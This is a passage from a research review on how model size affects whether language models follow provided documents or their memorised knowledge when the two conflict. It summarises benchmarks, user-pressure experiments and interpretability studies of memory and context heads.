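| Facts both models know | 20 | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| Facts only the large model knows | 60 | – | 6 (10%) |
| All facts the model knows | 20 or 80 | 6 (30%) | 16 (20%) |

On facts both models know, the large model keeps its memorised answer more often than the small one when the text contradicts it. Its average is lower only because the average includes 60 facts the large model knows weakly. Changing the set of questions can therefore reverse the conclusion more than once.

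Su and colleagues found lower memorisation ratios in larger models, but they filtered the questions separately for each model, so some of the decline could come from obscure facts that only the larger models knew. Li, Rawat and colleagues found that larger models followed altered passages less often. Unlearned facts can't explain this, because all five of their models knew the answers, but the larger ones may have known them more firmly.

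### Book authors and capital cities

*Memory vs. Context?* measured recall directly by asking its 31 models to complete statements such as "The capital of Hungary is" with no false sentence in front. Recall over the six kinds of fact rose with size in every family. It went from 13 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 per cent in the largest, and from 28 to 64 per cent in the Qwen3 base models.

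The Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models recalled no book authors. They therefore never gave the memorised author when a false sentence named another one, and would not have done so at any holding rate. We can't tell from this result how they would treat an author they knew. The steep rise with size on this kind of fact must come at least partly from larger models learning who wrote the books.

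"Recalled none" may be slightly too strong, because a model can have some trace of a fact that it never states. Every model gave the true author a higher probability than a random alternative at least half the time, but guessing would achieve half, so this guarantees very little.

Capitals and official languages are different because every model above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85 per cent of them, yet memorised answers still tended to rise with size. For capitals, we can put limits on the holding rate. It equals the model's share of memorised answers if the model knows every capital, and that share divided by 0.85 if it knows only 85 per cent of them. The table gives both limits for the single-sentence test, using averages over the ten groups of countries.

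| Base model | Memorised capitals | Holding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 39% | 39–46% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 64–76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34% | 34–40% |
| Pythia 12B | 44% | 44–52% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13% | 13–16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21% | 21–25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 23–27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 28% | 28–32% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 30% | 30–36% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 43% | 43–50% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67% | 67–79% |

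Differences in recall can explain an increase of at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18 times, in the share of answers that gave the memorised capital. That share roughly doubled in Qwen3 and more than doubled in Ministral-3, so the larger models in these two families more often kept to the capitals they knew. Pythia shows no steady trend above 1.4 billion parameters.

The limits rest on the assumption that a model that can complete "The capital of Hungary is" can also give the answer when the prompt is a question, as it was in the conflict test. They also apply only to a single false sentence, because nearly all the models answered from the source when it was a full passage.

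### Holding on under pressure from a user

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, show both how much a model knows and how often it holds to what it knows. They put 1,500 factual questions to several small models and counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered two differently worded versions of the question. A simulated user then argued for a particular false answer over up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, then insisting, and finally appealing to authority. The table counts a model as holding to a known fact whenever it did not adopt the false answer. This slightly overstates how often the models held to their knowledge, because they may sometimes have declined to answer or made a different mistake.

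| Model | Facts known | Held to, of those known | Held to, of all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 4 (4.1%) | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 13 (4.2%) | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 10 (10.3%) | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 42 (17.4%) | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 128 (44.6%) | 8.5% |

The larger Llama model gave three times as many memorised answers as the smaller one, entirely because it had memorised more facts. When the text contradicted a memorised answer, both models switched to the text's answer at the same rate. In Qwen, the largest model gave nearly thirteen times as many memorised answers as the smallest, because it had memorised about three times as many facts and was about four times as likely to keep a memorised answer when the text contradicted it.

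On the 78 questions that all three Qwen models knew, the largest adopted the false answer 44.9 percentage points less often than the smallest, so a change in the questions doesn't explain the Qwen result either. But the false answers came from an insistent user rather than a document. Nobody told these models to answer from what the user claimed, and developers often train models to resist this kind of pressure, so a model that resists a user could still follow a document such as a contract.

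In *ClashEval*, which did use documents, Claude 3 Opus kept its own answer in 58.5 per cent of cases where that answer was right and the document was wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 43.6 per cent, GPT-4o in 32.7 per cent and GPT-3.5 in 23.7 per cent. The models' sizes are unknown, and each knew a different set of facts, so this is only weak evidence of a size effect.

In the opposite case, where the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, Opus kept its answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than Sonnet at 5.1 per cent. A general preference for memory would have made Opus keep its wrong answers often too, so that preference alone does not explain why Opus so often kept its correct answers when the document was altered. Opus may have had lower confidence in its wrong answers, or it may have detected that the true documents were more plausible than the altered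 ones.

### How strongly a model knows a fact

"Knows" is a yes-or-no word for something that comes in degrees. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured the degree by asking each question in seven different wordings, without a source, and grouping the answers that agreed. Their measure of memory strength is

S = Σ (Nᵢ/7) ln(Nᵢ/7)

where Nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0. One dissenting answer lowers it to −0.41, and seven different answers lower it to −1.95. The "high" category ran from −0.25 to 0, so it contained only questions on which the model gave the same answer every time.

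They then gave the model one sentence supporting a different answer and offered three choices: the memorised answer, the new one or "uncertain". The memorised answer was whatever the model had said without a source, right or wrong, so every model had something to hold to on every question. These were the shares of memorised answers:

| | Natural Questions | PopQA (more obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|
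| Llama 2 7B | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 13.3% |

Memorised answers were more common when memories were stronger, and GPT-4 had the strongest memories. It gave memorised answers 50 per cent of the time, but this fell to 20.2 per cent when the evidence was stated twice and to 11.3 per cent when two paraphrases were added to the original sentence.

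Even within the same memory-strength category, the Llama models followed the evidence more often than the GPT models, so memory strength was not the whole explanation. Post-training may account for the rest, or the measure may be too coarse. A model that answers correctly 95 times in 100 and one that almost never fails will usually both give seven matching answers, so the "high" category can hide large differences in strength.

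The two Llama models also run against the expected order on Natural Questions, where the larger one had stronger memories but gave fewer memorised answers. When Li, Zhou and colleagues asked the smaller model to explain its choices, it seemed to be making reasoning errors. In a multiple-choice test, a model that misunderstands the evidence will sometimes pick the memorised answer by accident. Multiplying the chance that a model knows an answer by the chance that it holds to that answer doesn't account for these accidents.

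Other recent work also suggests that the strength of a model's memory matters. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that models resisted contradictions about world capitals more than contradictions about Olympic winners, which they knew less confidently, and that larger models relied more on memory. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), six models accepted false statements more often on facts they were unsure of than on facts they knew well. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports a similar gradient in current commercial models, based on how popular a fact is. None of these studies shows that size matters when memories are equally strong.

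### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues' scores avoid the question of whether a model "knows" a fact by measuring how far a text moves its probabilities. The persuasion score of a text c, placed before a question q, is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after that text, and p(a | q) is its average over all the texts in the experiment. A score of 0 means that the text made no difference. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of the texts. Equivalently, it is the amount by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

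Take two equally common texts, one claiming answer A and the other answer B. If a model gives whichever answer the text claims a probability of 0.9, each text scores

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and susceptibility is 0.37. If the model instead gives A a probability of 0.9 after the first text and 0.8 after the second, susceptibility falls to about 0.01. The model answers A almost regardless of what it reads.

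Du and colleagues' experiment included invented people and places, which no model of any size can have memorised facts about, so it shows how models respond to a text when they have no competing knowledge. For real entities, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model tended to be less susceptible to the provided text when the entity had appeared more often with the relevant answer in its training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Larger Pythia models also distinguished more sharply between statements that mentioned the entity in the question and statements that did not, which suggests better reading as well as firmer memory.

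### Separating strength from preference

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, come closest to separating how strongly a model knows a fact from how far others can move it. They tested 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, again with social pressure and not documents. For a true answer a and a false answer b, they define the truth margin as

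S₀ = ln P(a) − ln P(b)

and measure it again under pressure as Sₜ. The model gives up the true answer when the pressure lowers the margin by more than S₀. When comparing two models, they used only questions on which both had preferred the true answer.

Suppose a small model starts with a margin of 1 and the pressure reduces it by 2. The margin ends at −1, so the model switches to the false answer. A large model starts with a margin of 4 and the pressure reduces it by 2.5. Its margin falls further than the small model's, but it started high enough to end at 1.5, so the model keeps the true answer.

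De Marez and colleagues found roughly this pattern in base models, whose margins grew with size while their sensitivity to pressure rose slightly. In instruction-tuned models, margins grew faster and sensitivity fell. Larger base models therefore appear to have firmer knowledge without being less responsive to pressure, while larger instruction-tuned models seem to have changed in both respects.

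Even the change in margin is not a clean measure of willingness to listen, because it can depend on where the margin started. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the combination of memory and evidence with a formula that makes this visible:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push

The log-odds compare the model's own answer with the proposed one, and the push is negative when the evidence favours the proposed answer. The weight w measures how much of its initial preference the model keeps. An ideal reasoner would have w = 1, because it would add the new evidence to its existing belief without discounting either.

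With w = 0.5 and a push of −1, a model that starts at 1 ends at −0.5, a drop of 1.5. A model that starts at 4 ends at 1, a drop of 3. The second model appears twice as sensitive, although w and the push are the same for both. This could explain some of the greater sensitivity of large base models. De Marez and colleagues warn that a more confident model moves further under the same pressure.

Kawada and Kellis estimated w on arithmetic problems, for answers proposed either by a user or by a tool such as a calculator.

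| Model | w, answer from a user | w, answer from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The larger models mostly gave their initial preference more weight, especially against a tool. For example, with a tool as the source, Qwen3 4B would reduce an initial preference of 5 (odds of about 148 to 1) to 0.55 (less than 2 to 1), while Qwen3 32B would reduce it to 1.65 (about 5 to 1). This is the best evidence that size changes the weight itself and not just the strength of what the model knows. But every weight in the table is below 1, so even the larger models undervalued their own answers.

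Size alone doesn't determine the weight, though. Llama 3.3 70B had a weight of 0.85 against a user, while Llama 3.1 70B had 0.65. That difference is bigger than the one between the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models. The weights may also differ for memorised facts, because a model's initial preference about a sum comes at least partly from calculation.

### What a matched comparison would settle

The missing experiment would use documents and facts matched for strength in the models' memory. Experimenters would choose facts for which a small and a large model from one family, before seeing any source, have the same log-odds between the true answer and a false one. Both models would then read the same passage, altered to state the false answer, with the same instruction to answer from it.

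One test is to give a larger and a smaller model passages altered to contradict facts that both know equally well. If they followed the passages equally often, size would affect faithfulness in such conflicts only through what the models know and how strongly they know it. If the larger model kept the true answer more often, it would either prefer memory more than the strength of its knowledge explains or be better at noticing that the passages had been altered. If it followed the passages more often, its better reading or instruction-following would outweigh any preference for memory.

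Large models have learned most facts better than small ones, so the facts that both have learned equally well would be an unusual sample. Experimenters could instead teach both models the same invented facts until the facts' log-odds matched across the two models, then contradict those facts in a passage. This would control for how strongly the facts were learned, but facts learned in brief fine-tuning may not behave like facts learned over all of pretraining.

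This experiment gives only part of the answer to a lawyer choosing a model to read contracts. A large model comes with everything it has memorised, however strongly, and if it overrides a clause, the client doesn't care whether preference or knowledge was the cause. The distinction matters more to a developer deciding what to change. If larger models override the text only because they have memorised facts more strongly, the developer has to train them to set aside well-known facts when a task calls for it. If larger models also give their own answers more weight, the differences between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 suggest that training can alter that weight without changing the model's size.

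## How memory and source compete inside the network

The argument that larger models hold on to what they memorised is a claim about which parts of a network gain most from size. Researchers can test such claims by switching off individual parts and checking whether the memorised answer or the one in the provided text becomes more likely.

### The running sum

The language models discussed here are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector. Each layer uses these vectors to calculate updates and adds them to the vectors, so the vector at each position is a running sum that includes every update so far. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the sum at the final token with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary.

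Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head carries information from one position to another. It gives each token up to the current one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs

Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, aⱼ is its weight and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head carries over. In a copying head, W has the effect that putting weight on "London" raises the score of "London" as the next word.

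A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and takes in nothing from the others. Its output is

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

where each vᵢ is a vector fixed in training and mᵢ measures how well the running sum matches a stored pattern that belongs to vᵢ. If one pattern responds to "capital of France" and its vector points towards "Paris", the layer recalls the fact. Many researchers therefore regard the feed-forward layers as the place where a model keeps most of its knowledge.

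Because the components only add to the sum, a word's final score is a total of their contributions. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write it in this form:

score = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward layers + contribution of the last token's initial vector

The formula omits a normalisation step just before the scores. It can also make the components seem more independent than they are, because what a late component adds to the sum depends on what earlier ones have already added.

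### Paris against London

Suppose the source is "The capital of France is London" and the question asks for the capital of France. The invented example below groups the components into those that recall "Paris" and those that copy "London". It assumes everything else affects the two words equally, and the last column treats "Paris" and "London" as the only possible answers.

| | Memory adds to "Paris" | Copying adds to "London" | Leading answer | Its probability |
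|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2 | 3 | London, by 1 | 73% |
| Large model A | 5 | 4 | Paris, by 1 | 73% |
| Large model B | 5 | 7 | London, by 2 | 88% |

Memory and copying are both stronger in the two large models than in the small one, but model A stops following the source, while model B follows it more firmly than the small model did. In model B, memory grew proportionally more than copying (2.5 times against 2.3), yet London's lead still widened because it depends on the difference in points. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model follows the source. There is also no reason to expect memory and copying to grow at the same rate, since Kukreja and colleagues found that random words gained influence with size while false statements lost it.

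### Repetition in training

Repeating a fact in training strengthens the memory contribution, with diminishing returns. As in fine-tuning, each repetition pushes up the score of the correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Let s be the lead of "Paris" over its only rival, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If nothing else changes, then after t repetitions

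s + eˢ = kt + constant

where k depends on the learning rate. Once the fact is well learned, eˢ dominates the left-hand side and the lead grows roughly as the logarithm of t. Ten times as many repetitions add about ln 10, or 2.3 points, which would be enough to reverse the result in the small model above.

This calculation is only a sketch, because real facts share parameters. It agrees in form with the formula from Smith and colleagues, in which accuracy is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of a topic's coverage. It also helps to explain why Yu and colleagues found that models keep to the memorised capitals of frequently mentioned countries. More training strengthens copying as well as recall, probably through every document that repeats a name.

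Extra parameters give a network more room for such facts, so recall rises with size as well as with repetition.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the memorised answer and the answer in the text reach the final token. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (about 6 billion parameters) single false sentences, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and kept only capitals that the models knew.

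Jin and colleagues first zeroed the output of a few neighbouring layers at a time. Removing early feed-forward layers changed the prediction considerably, while removing late ones changed it little or not at all. Attention in the middle and late layers was crucial. They then blocked attention from the final token to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. The memorised answer therefore also depends on attention. They suggest that early feed-forward layers add facts about the country to the vector for "France", and that late attention heads then extract "Paris" from it.

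Some of these late heads, the memory heads, favoured the memorised answer, and others, the context heads, favoured the source's. To measure a head's importance, Jin and colleagues ran the prompt normally, ran it again with the false answer replaced by a placeholder, and then inserted that head's output from the second run into the first while holding all the other heads fixed. They scored the head by how much this changed the gap between the two answers. Averaged over eight models, removing a small fraction of the context heads raised the share of memorised capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing a small fraction of the memory heads raised the share of answers from the source from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. In most cases, therefore, both answers must be available inside the network, whichever one the model gives.

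In a variation with one true and one false sentence, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6 per cent of the time, but the blocking experiment showed that it was now copying the name from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". This result is relevant to the tests by Su and colleagues, which also supplied two opposing texts.

*Memory vs. Context?* gives some support for the late timing. The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to the running sum after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. In every model family they tested, the scores for the memorised and planted capitals diverged clearly only in the second half of the network.

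Jin and colleagues tested eight models, including three pairs, each from a single family, though they did not set out to study size. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers before they removed any heads.

| Model | Capital, one sentence | Capital, document | Official language | Country of a city | Continent of a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 40.5 | 36.3 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 19.2 |
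| OPT 2.7B | 40.2 | 46.6 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 53.3 | 74.8 | 49.7 | 41.3 | 39.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 59.7 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 95.5 | 18.8 | 52.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 5.6 |

The larger model gave the memorised answer more often in only four of the 15 comparisons. In Llama 2, the only increase was on questions about capitals where a single sentence contradicted the memorised answer, and much of the evidence for a size effect comes from this test. The table shows no general trend with size, but it can't rule one out over a wider range because the larger model in each pair is only about twice the size of the smaller one.

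### Correct sources that get lost

Sun and colleagues studied cases where the source was right but the model still departed from it. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions in which human annotators had marked unsupported statements.

They devised a score for each kind of component. For an attention head, they took the 10% of source tokens it attended to most and compared their final vectors with the vector of the word being written, scoring the head by how similar they were. For a feed-forward layer, they applied the logit lens before and after the layer and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In unsupported responses, attention heads scored lower and late feed-forward layers changed the predictions more.

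Head scores were lower for unsupported statements in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, which suggests the measure is not very specific to copying. An unsupported statement will resemble the source less whichever tokens a head selects, so the score would fall even for heads that have nothing to do with copying. However, the drop tended to be larger in heads that behaved more like copying heads (correlation 0.41).

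Sun and colleagues also checked whether the copying heads had attended to the wrong passage. For each unsupported statement, GPT-4o judged whether the passage with the most attention contained the information that the response had got wrong, and in 77.5 per cent of cases it did. So the network usually attended to the right passage but lost the information later, perhaps because other heads suppressed what the copying heads had carried over.

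To test causation, researchers replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of the model's truthful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. These components therefore matter for truthful responses. The test is weaker evidence that they cause unsupported responses, because a tenfold increase is far outside the network's normal operating range.

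Combining the two scores gave a detector of unsupported responses. Given one unsupported and one truthful response, it would rank them correctly about 75 per cent of the time for Llama 2 7B and 82 per cent for Llama 2 13B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The balance between copying and recall evidently explains some of the failures, but many others have a different cause or are not detected by these measures.

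The role of the late feed-forward layers remains unsettled. Jin and colleagues could remove them with little effect, whereas Sun and colleagues did damage by amplifying them. The two results are compatible if other components can make up for a missing layer but can't cancel an overactive one. The models and tasks also differed, as one study used one-word answers naming capitals and the other used whole paragraphs. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), Augenstein's group could also remove most of the feed-forward neurons in the layers they examined without changing the predictions much, and they suspect that attention weights hold knowledge as well.

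### Muting feed-forward layers

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model more faithful by silencing some of the layers that seem to supply memorised facts. They asked Llama 3 8B questions without a source and sorted its answers by whether they agreed with a correct document. When an answer conflicted with the document, more neurons were active in the feed-forward parts of layers 20 to 29. They silenced the eight feed-forward layers with the largest difference, and the conflicting answers became less probable.

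The sorting records whether the model's memory was right, not whether the model had read a document and departed from it, so some of the extra activity may be a sign of wrong answers in general. The paper also contradicts itself about the side effects of silencing the layers. It reports in one place that this made the agreeing answers more probable and in another that it made them slightly less probable.

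The full method adds fine-tuning on 32,580 examples that reward answers based on the source. Huang and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. In CoFaithfulQA, the sources are true and contradict wrong answers that a model had memorised, while in ConFiQA the sources contain planted falsehoods. They report that the share of answers matching the source rose by 6.17 percentage points on CoFaithfulQA and by 54.63 points on ConFiQA, from 15.2 to 69.8 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives the unmodified model's ConFiQA score as 22.5 per cent, which would reduce the gain to 47.3 points.

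These gains belong to the combination. On CoFaithfulQA, Huang and colleagues also tested the two steps separately:

| Llama 3 8B | Answers matching the source | Answers matching memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers silenced, no fine-tuning | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning, no layers silenced | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either step alone achieves most of the improvement. After fine-tuning, silencing the layers removes a few more memorised answers but adds almost no answers that match the source. The feed-forward layers are not clearly special either. Silencing the attention parts of the same number of layers, also with fine-tuning, gave 68.4 and 6.8 per cent. When Huang and colleagues silenced ten feed-forward layers instead of eight, answers from the source fell sharply, so these layers must do more than recall facts.

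They also applied the full method to five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives the memorisation ratio before and after.

| Qwen2.5 | False sources, before | False sources, after | True sources, before | True sources, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26% | 11% | 19% | 10% |
| 1.5B | 28% | 11% | 16% | 10% |
| 3B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
| 7B | 59% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| 14B | 84% | 11% | 20% | 8% |

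The unmodified models show one of the steepest size trends in this literature when the source is false. The ratio exaggerates the trend somewhat, because at least 59 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers matched neither the source nor the memorised fact. There is hardly any trend with true sources. After treatment, the trend with false sources also disappears, even though the models are no smaller. Because the treatment includes fine-tuning, this result doesn't show that overactive feed-forward layers caused the trend.

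### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a component's role can reverse when the prompt changes, whereas the studies described so far treat it as fixed. They gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, prompts that contradicted capitals it had memorised, using either one false sentence or a coherent passage that elaborated the same falsehood, and switched off attention heads one at a time. The table shows the changes in probability, in percentage points, for the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer in the single-sentence test.

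| Head removed | Planted answer, one sentence | Planted answer, passage | Memorised answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | +7 |

With one sentence, all four heads were working against the source, since the planted answer gained when they were gone. With the passage, the last two were working for it. In the terms that Jin and colleagues use, the same head is a memory head for one prompt and a context head for another. (Li, Chen and Tong apply the labels the other way round here, naming a head after the answer that its removal favours.)

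Whole layers behaved similarly. Removing almost any layer made the memorised answer less likely when there was no false source, but more likely when the passage was present. None of the 26 layers, when removed, made the memorised answer more likely in all three conditions.

The effects of removing several heads are also not additive. With the passage provided, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most effective head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the running sum that later heads receive, and some of those heads then switch roles.

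Li, Chen and Tong show how this can happen in a miniature transformer with two layers and one head in each. It learns to recall facts about a subject and to repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They prove that one second-layer head can do both jobs and that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces such a head. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the memorised answer if

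r × eᵘ > c × eᵛ

where u and v are the head's raw attention scores for the subject and for the word to be copied, r is the strength of recall and c is the strength of copying. With u = 1, r = 2, v = 2 and c = 1, recall comes to 5.4 and copying to 7.4, so the source wins. If further training on the fact raises r to 3, recall comes to 8.2 and memory wins. In this miniature the strengths depend partly on how many training examples of each kind the model has seen.

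The miniature also explains why removing heads can backfire. Removing the first-layer head stops the second-layer head from copying, so that it only recalls memorised facts. A researcher who has already classed the second-layer head as a context head will remove it too, and lose the memorised answer. Li, Chen and Tong avoid this by running the model twice, recording the outputs of the chosen heads in the first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. Their results show that a false passage had outweighed Gemma's memorised facts without erasing them. Across six kinds of fact, the share of memorised answers Gemma gave despite a false passage rose from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent, close to the 78.1 per cent it gave without one.

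The additive formula is consistent with these findings, because the contributions in any single run still sum to the final score. But a model does not have one fixed memory strength and one fixed copying strength, since both depend on the prompt. Llama 2 7B gave the memorised capital 95.5 per cent of the time with the documents that Jin and colleagues used, and 0.0 per cent with the passages from Li, Chen and Tong. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that position also matters. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, moving the unrelated prose from after the false sentence to before it lowered the planted capital's share from 92.5 to 40.7 per cent. The move put the false sentence directly before the question, where it should have had the most effect if copying heads simply favoured recent text.

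The effect of model size is hard to trace to particular components. Jin and colleagues mapped memory and context heads in three pairs of differently sized models, but did not compare the heads' strength within each pair. Sun and colleagues analysed the components of one 7-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model, and Li, Chen and Tong worked mainly with Gemma 2B. None of the four studies tracked the same components across different sizes of one model family. Even a full count of memory heads in a small and a large model would apply only to the prompts used to find them, because a longer passage could turn some of those heads into context heads.

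## Do tests with planted falsehoods predict behaviour on real documents?

Two studies from 2024 give conflicting impressions of how size affects faithfulness in Llama 2 models. On falsified passages, the 13-billion-parameter model was less faithful than the 7-billion one. On genuine documents that corrected a model's mistake, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models behaved almost identically, and both nearly always dropped their original answer. Most of the evidence that larger models stick to memorised knowledge comes from falsified text, but most of the documents people give to models are true, so it matters which result better predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

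### Two tests of Llama 2

The first result comes from ConFiQA, a benchmark that Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built alongside a training method in *Context-DPO*. They chose facts about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages, so that the models would know them well. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, and they then replaced the relevant name with another throughout. In one item, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American and Željko Komšić becomes president of the United States. The question is who heads the country Moore is a citizen of. A faithful model answers Komšić, and a model that relies on memory answers Charles III.

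| Llama 2 Chat | 7B: planted answer | 7B: memorised answer | 7B: memorisation ratio | 13B: planted answer | 13B: memorised answer | 13B: memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 61.5% | 25.6% | 29.4% | 55.3% | 29.0% | 34.4% |
| Chain of facts, one false | 45.4% | 26.8% | 37.1% | 43.0% | 33.7% | 43.9% |
| Chain of facts, all false | 38.8% | 24.7% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 28.0% | 44.2% |

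The larger model did worse on all three sets. Bi and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tends to decline as models grow or become more advanced, and they report a ratio of 82.5 per cent for GPT-4o on single facts. But these two Llama models are their only pair from the same generation of one family, and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller.

The scoring may also penalise well-informed models. A response counts as following the passage only if it neither denies the planted answer nor mentions the original one. A model that knows the original, true answer and adds it after reporting the planted one is therefore scored as answering from memory.

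In the second study, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions from six collections without giving it a source, and kept the questions it got wrong. For example, a model might say that the disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 was malaria. They then supplied the real passage, which says cholera, and asked again. A separate program removed cases where the first answer was vague and did not contradict the passage.

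The first row of the table divides the number of conflicts by the total number of questions. The other rows average the results over the six collections.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which memory and document conflict | 49% | 37% |
| In a conflict, keeps its own wrong answer | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| In a conflict, gives the document's answer | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| In a conflict, gives some other answer | 21.3% | 19.8% |

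These figures give two of the terms in the formula for drift, the rate of conflict c and the rate of keeping to memory h. The larger model had about a quarter fewer conflicts, as the reading view predicts for true documents. Multiplying c by h gives the share of all questions with this kind of error, which is less than 1 per cent for either model, so even a doubling of h with size would make little difference here.

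Many of the "other" answers are not misreadings, although they look like a much bigger problem. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 such answers from another model, Mixtral, on one collection and found that 42 had the wrong format and another 23 were correct. Scoring also affects the main result. When they required word-for-word matches and did not remove vague answers, the smaller Llama model appeared to keep its own answer in 2 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the collection.

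The comparison has weaknesses. Only the larger model ran with its parameters stored at reduced precision, which may have lowered its performance. Kortukov and colleagues also chose the prompt wording that gave the most accurate answers and always supplied a passage containing the right answer, so a search system in ordinary use would do worse.

The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of memory. ConFiQA contradicts facts that a model has probably seen thousands of times. A true document contradicts a model only where the model is wrong, and wrong answers are often little more than guesses. *ClashEval* shows the same contrast within one model. Claude 3 Opus often kept its correct answers when an altered document contradicted them, but rarely kept its wrong answers when the document was true. A test with planted falsehoods therefore measures h where it is highest, and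 can't estimate how often a model will reject a correct document.

### When the document also mentions the wrong answer

Kortukov and colleagues found one way that memory interferes with reading real documents. A model is more likely to keep a wrong first answer if that answer appears in the document, an effect they call parametric bias. In one example, the question is who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the passage says that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that first answered Beyoncé is more likely to repeat that answer than if the passage did not mention her. Across the six collections, the smaller Llama model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the document contained it.

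The researchers tested the cause by adding the model's wrong answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text", which a careful reader would ignore. On average, this made the 7-billion-parameter model keep its wrong answer 7.9 points more often, and the 70-billion-parameter one 4.8 points more often. They therefore suggest that a larger model could remedy the problem, though at greater expense.

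The rest of their evidence gives that suggestion little support. When the wrong answer occurred naturally in the document, the average effect was nearly the same in the smaller model (7.3 points) and the larger one (6.7 points). When the prompt included a few worked examples, the larger model kept its wrong answers more often than the smaller one (3.2 per cent of cases against 1.9 per cent).

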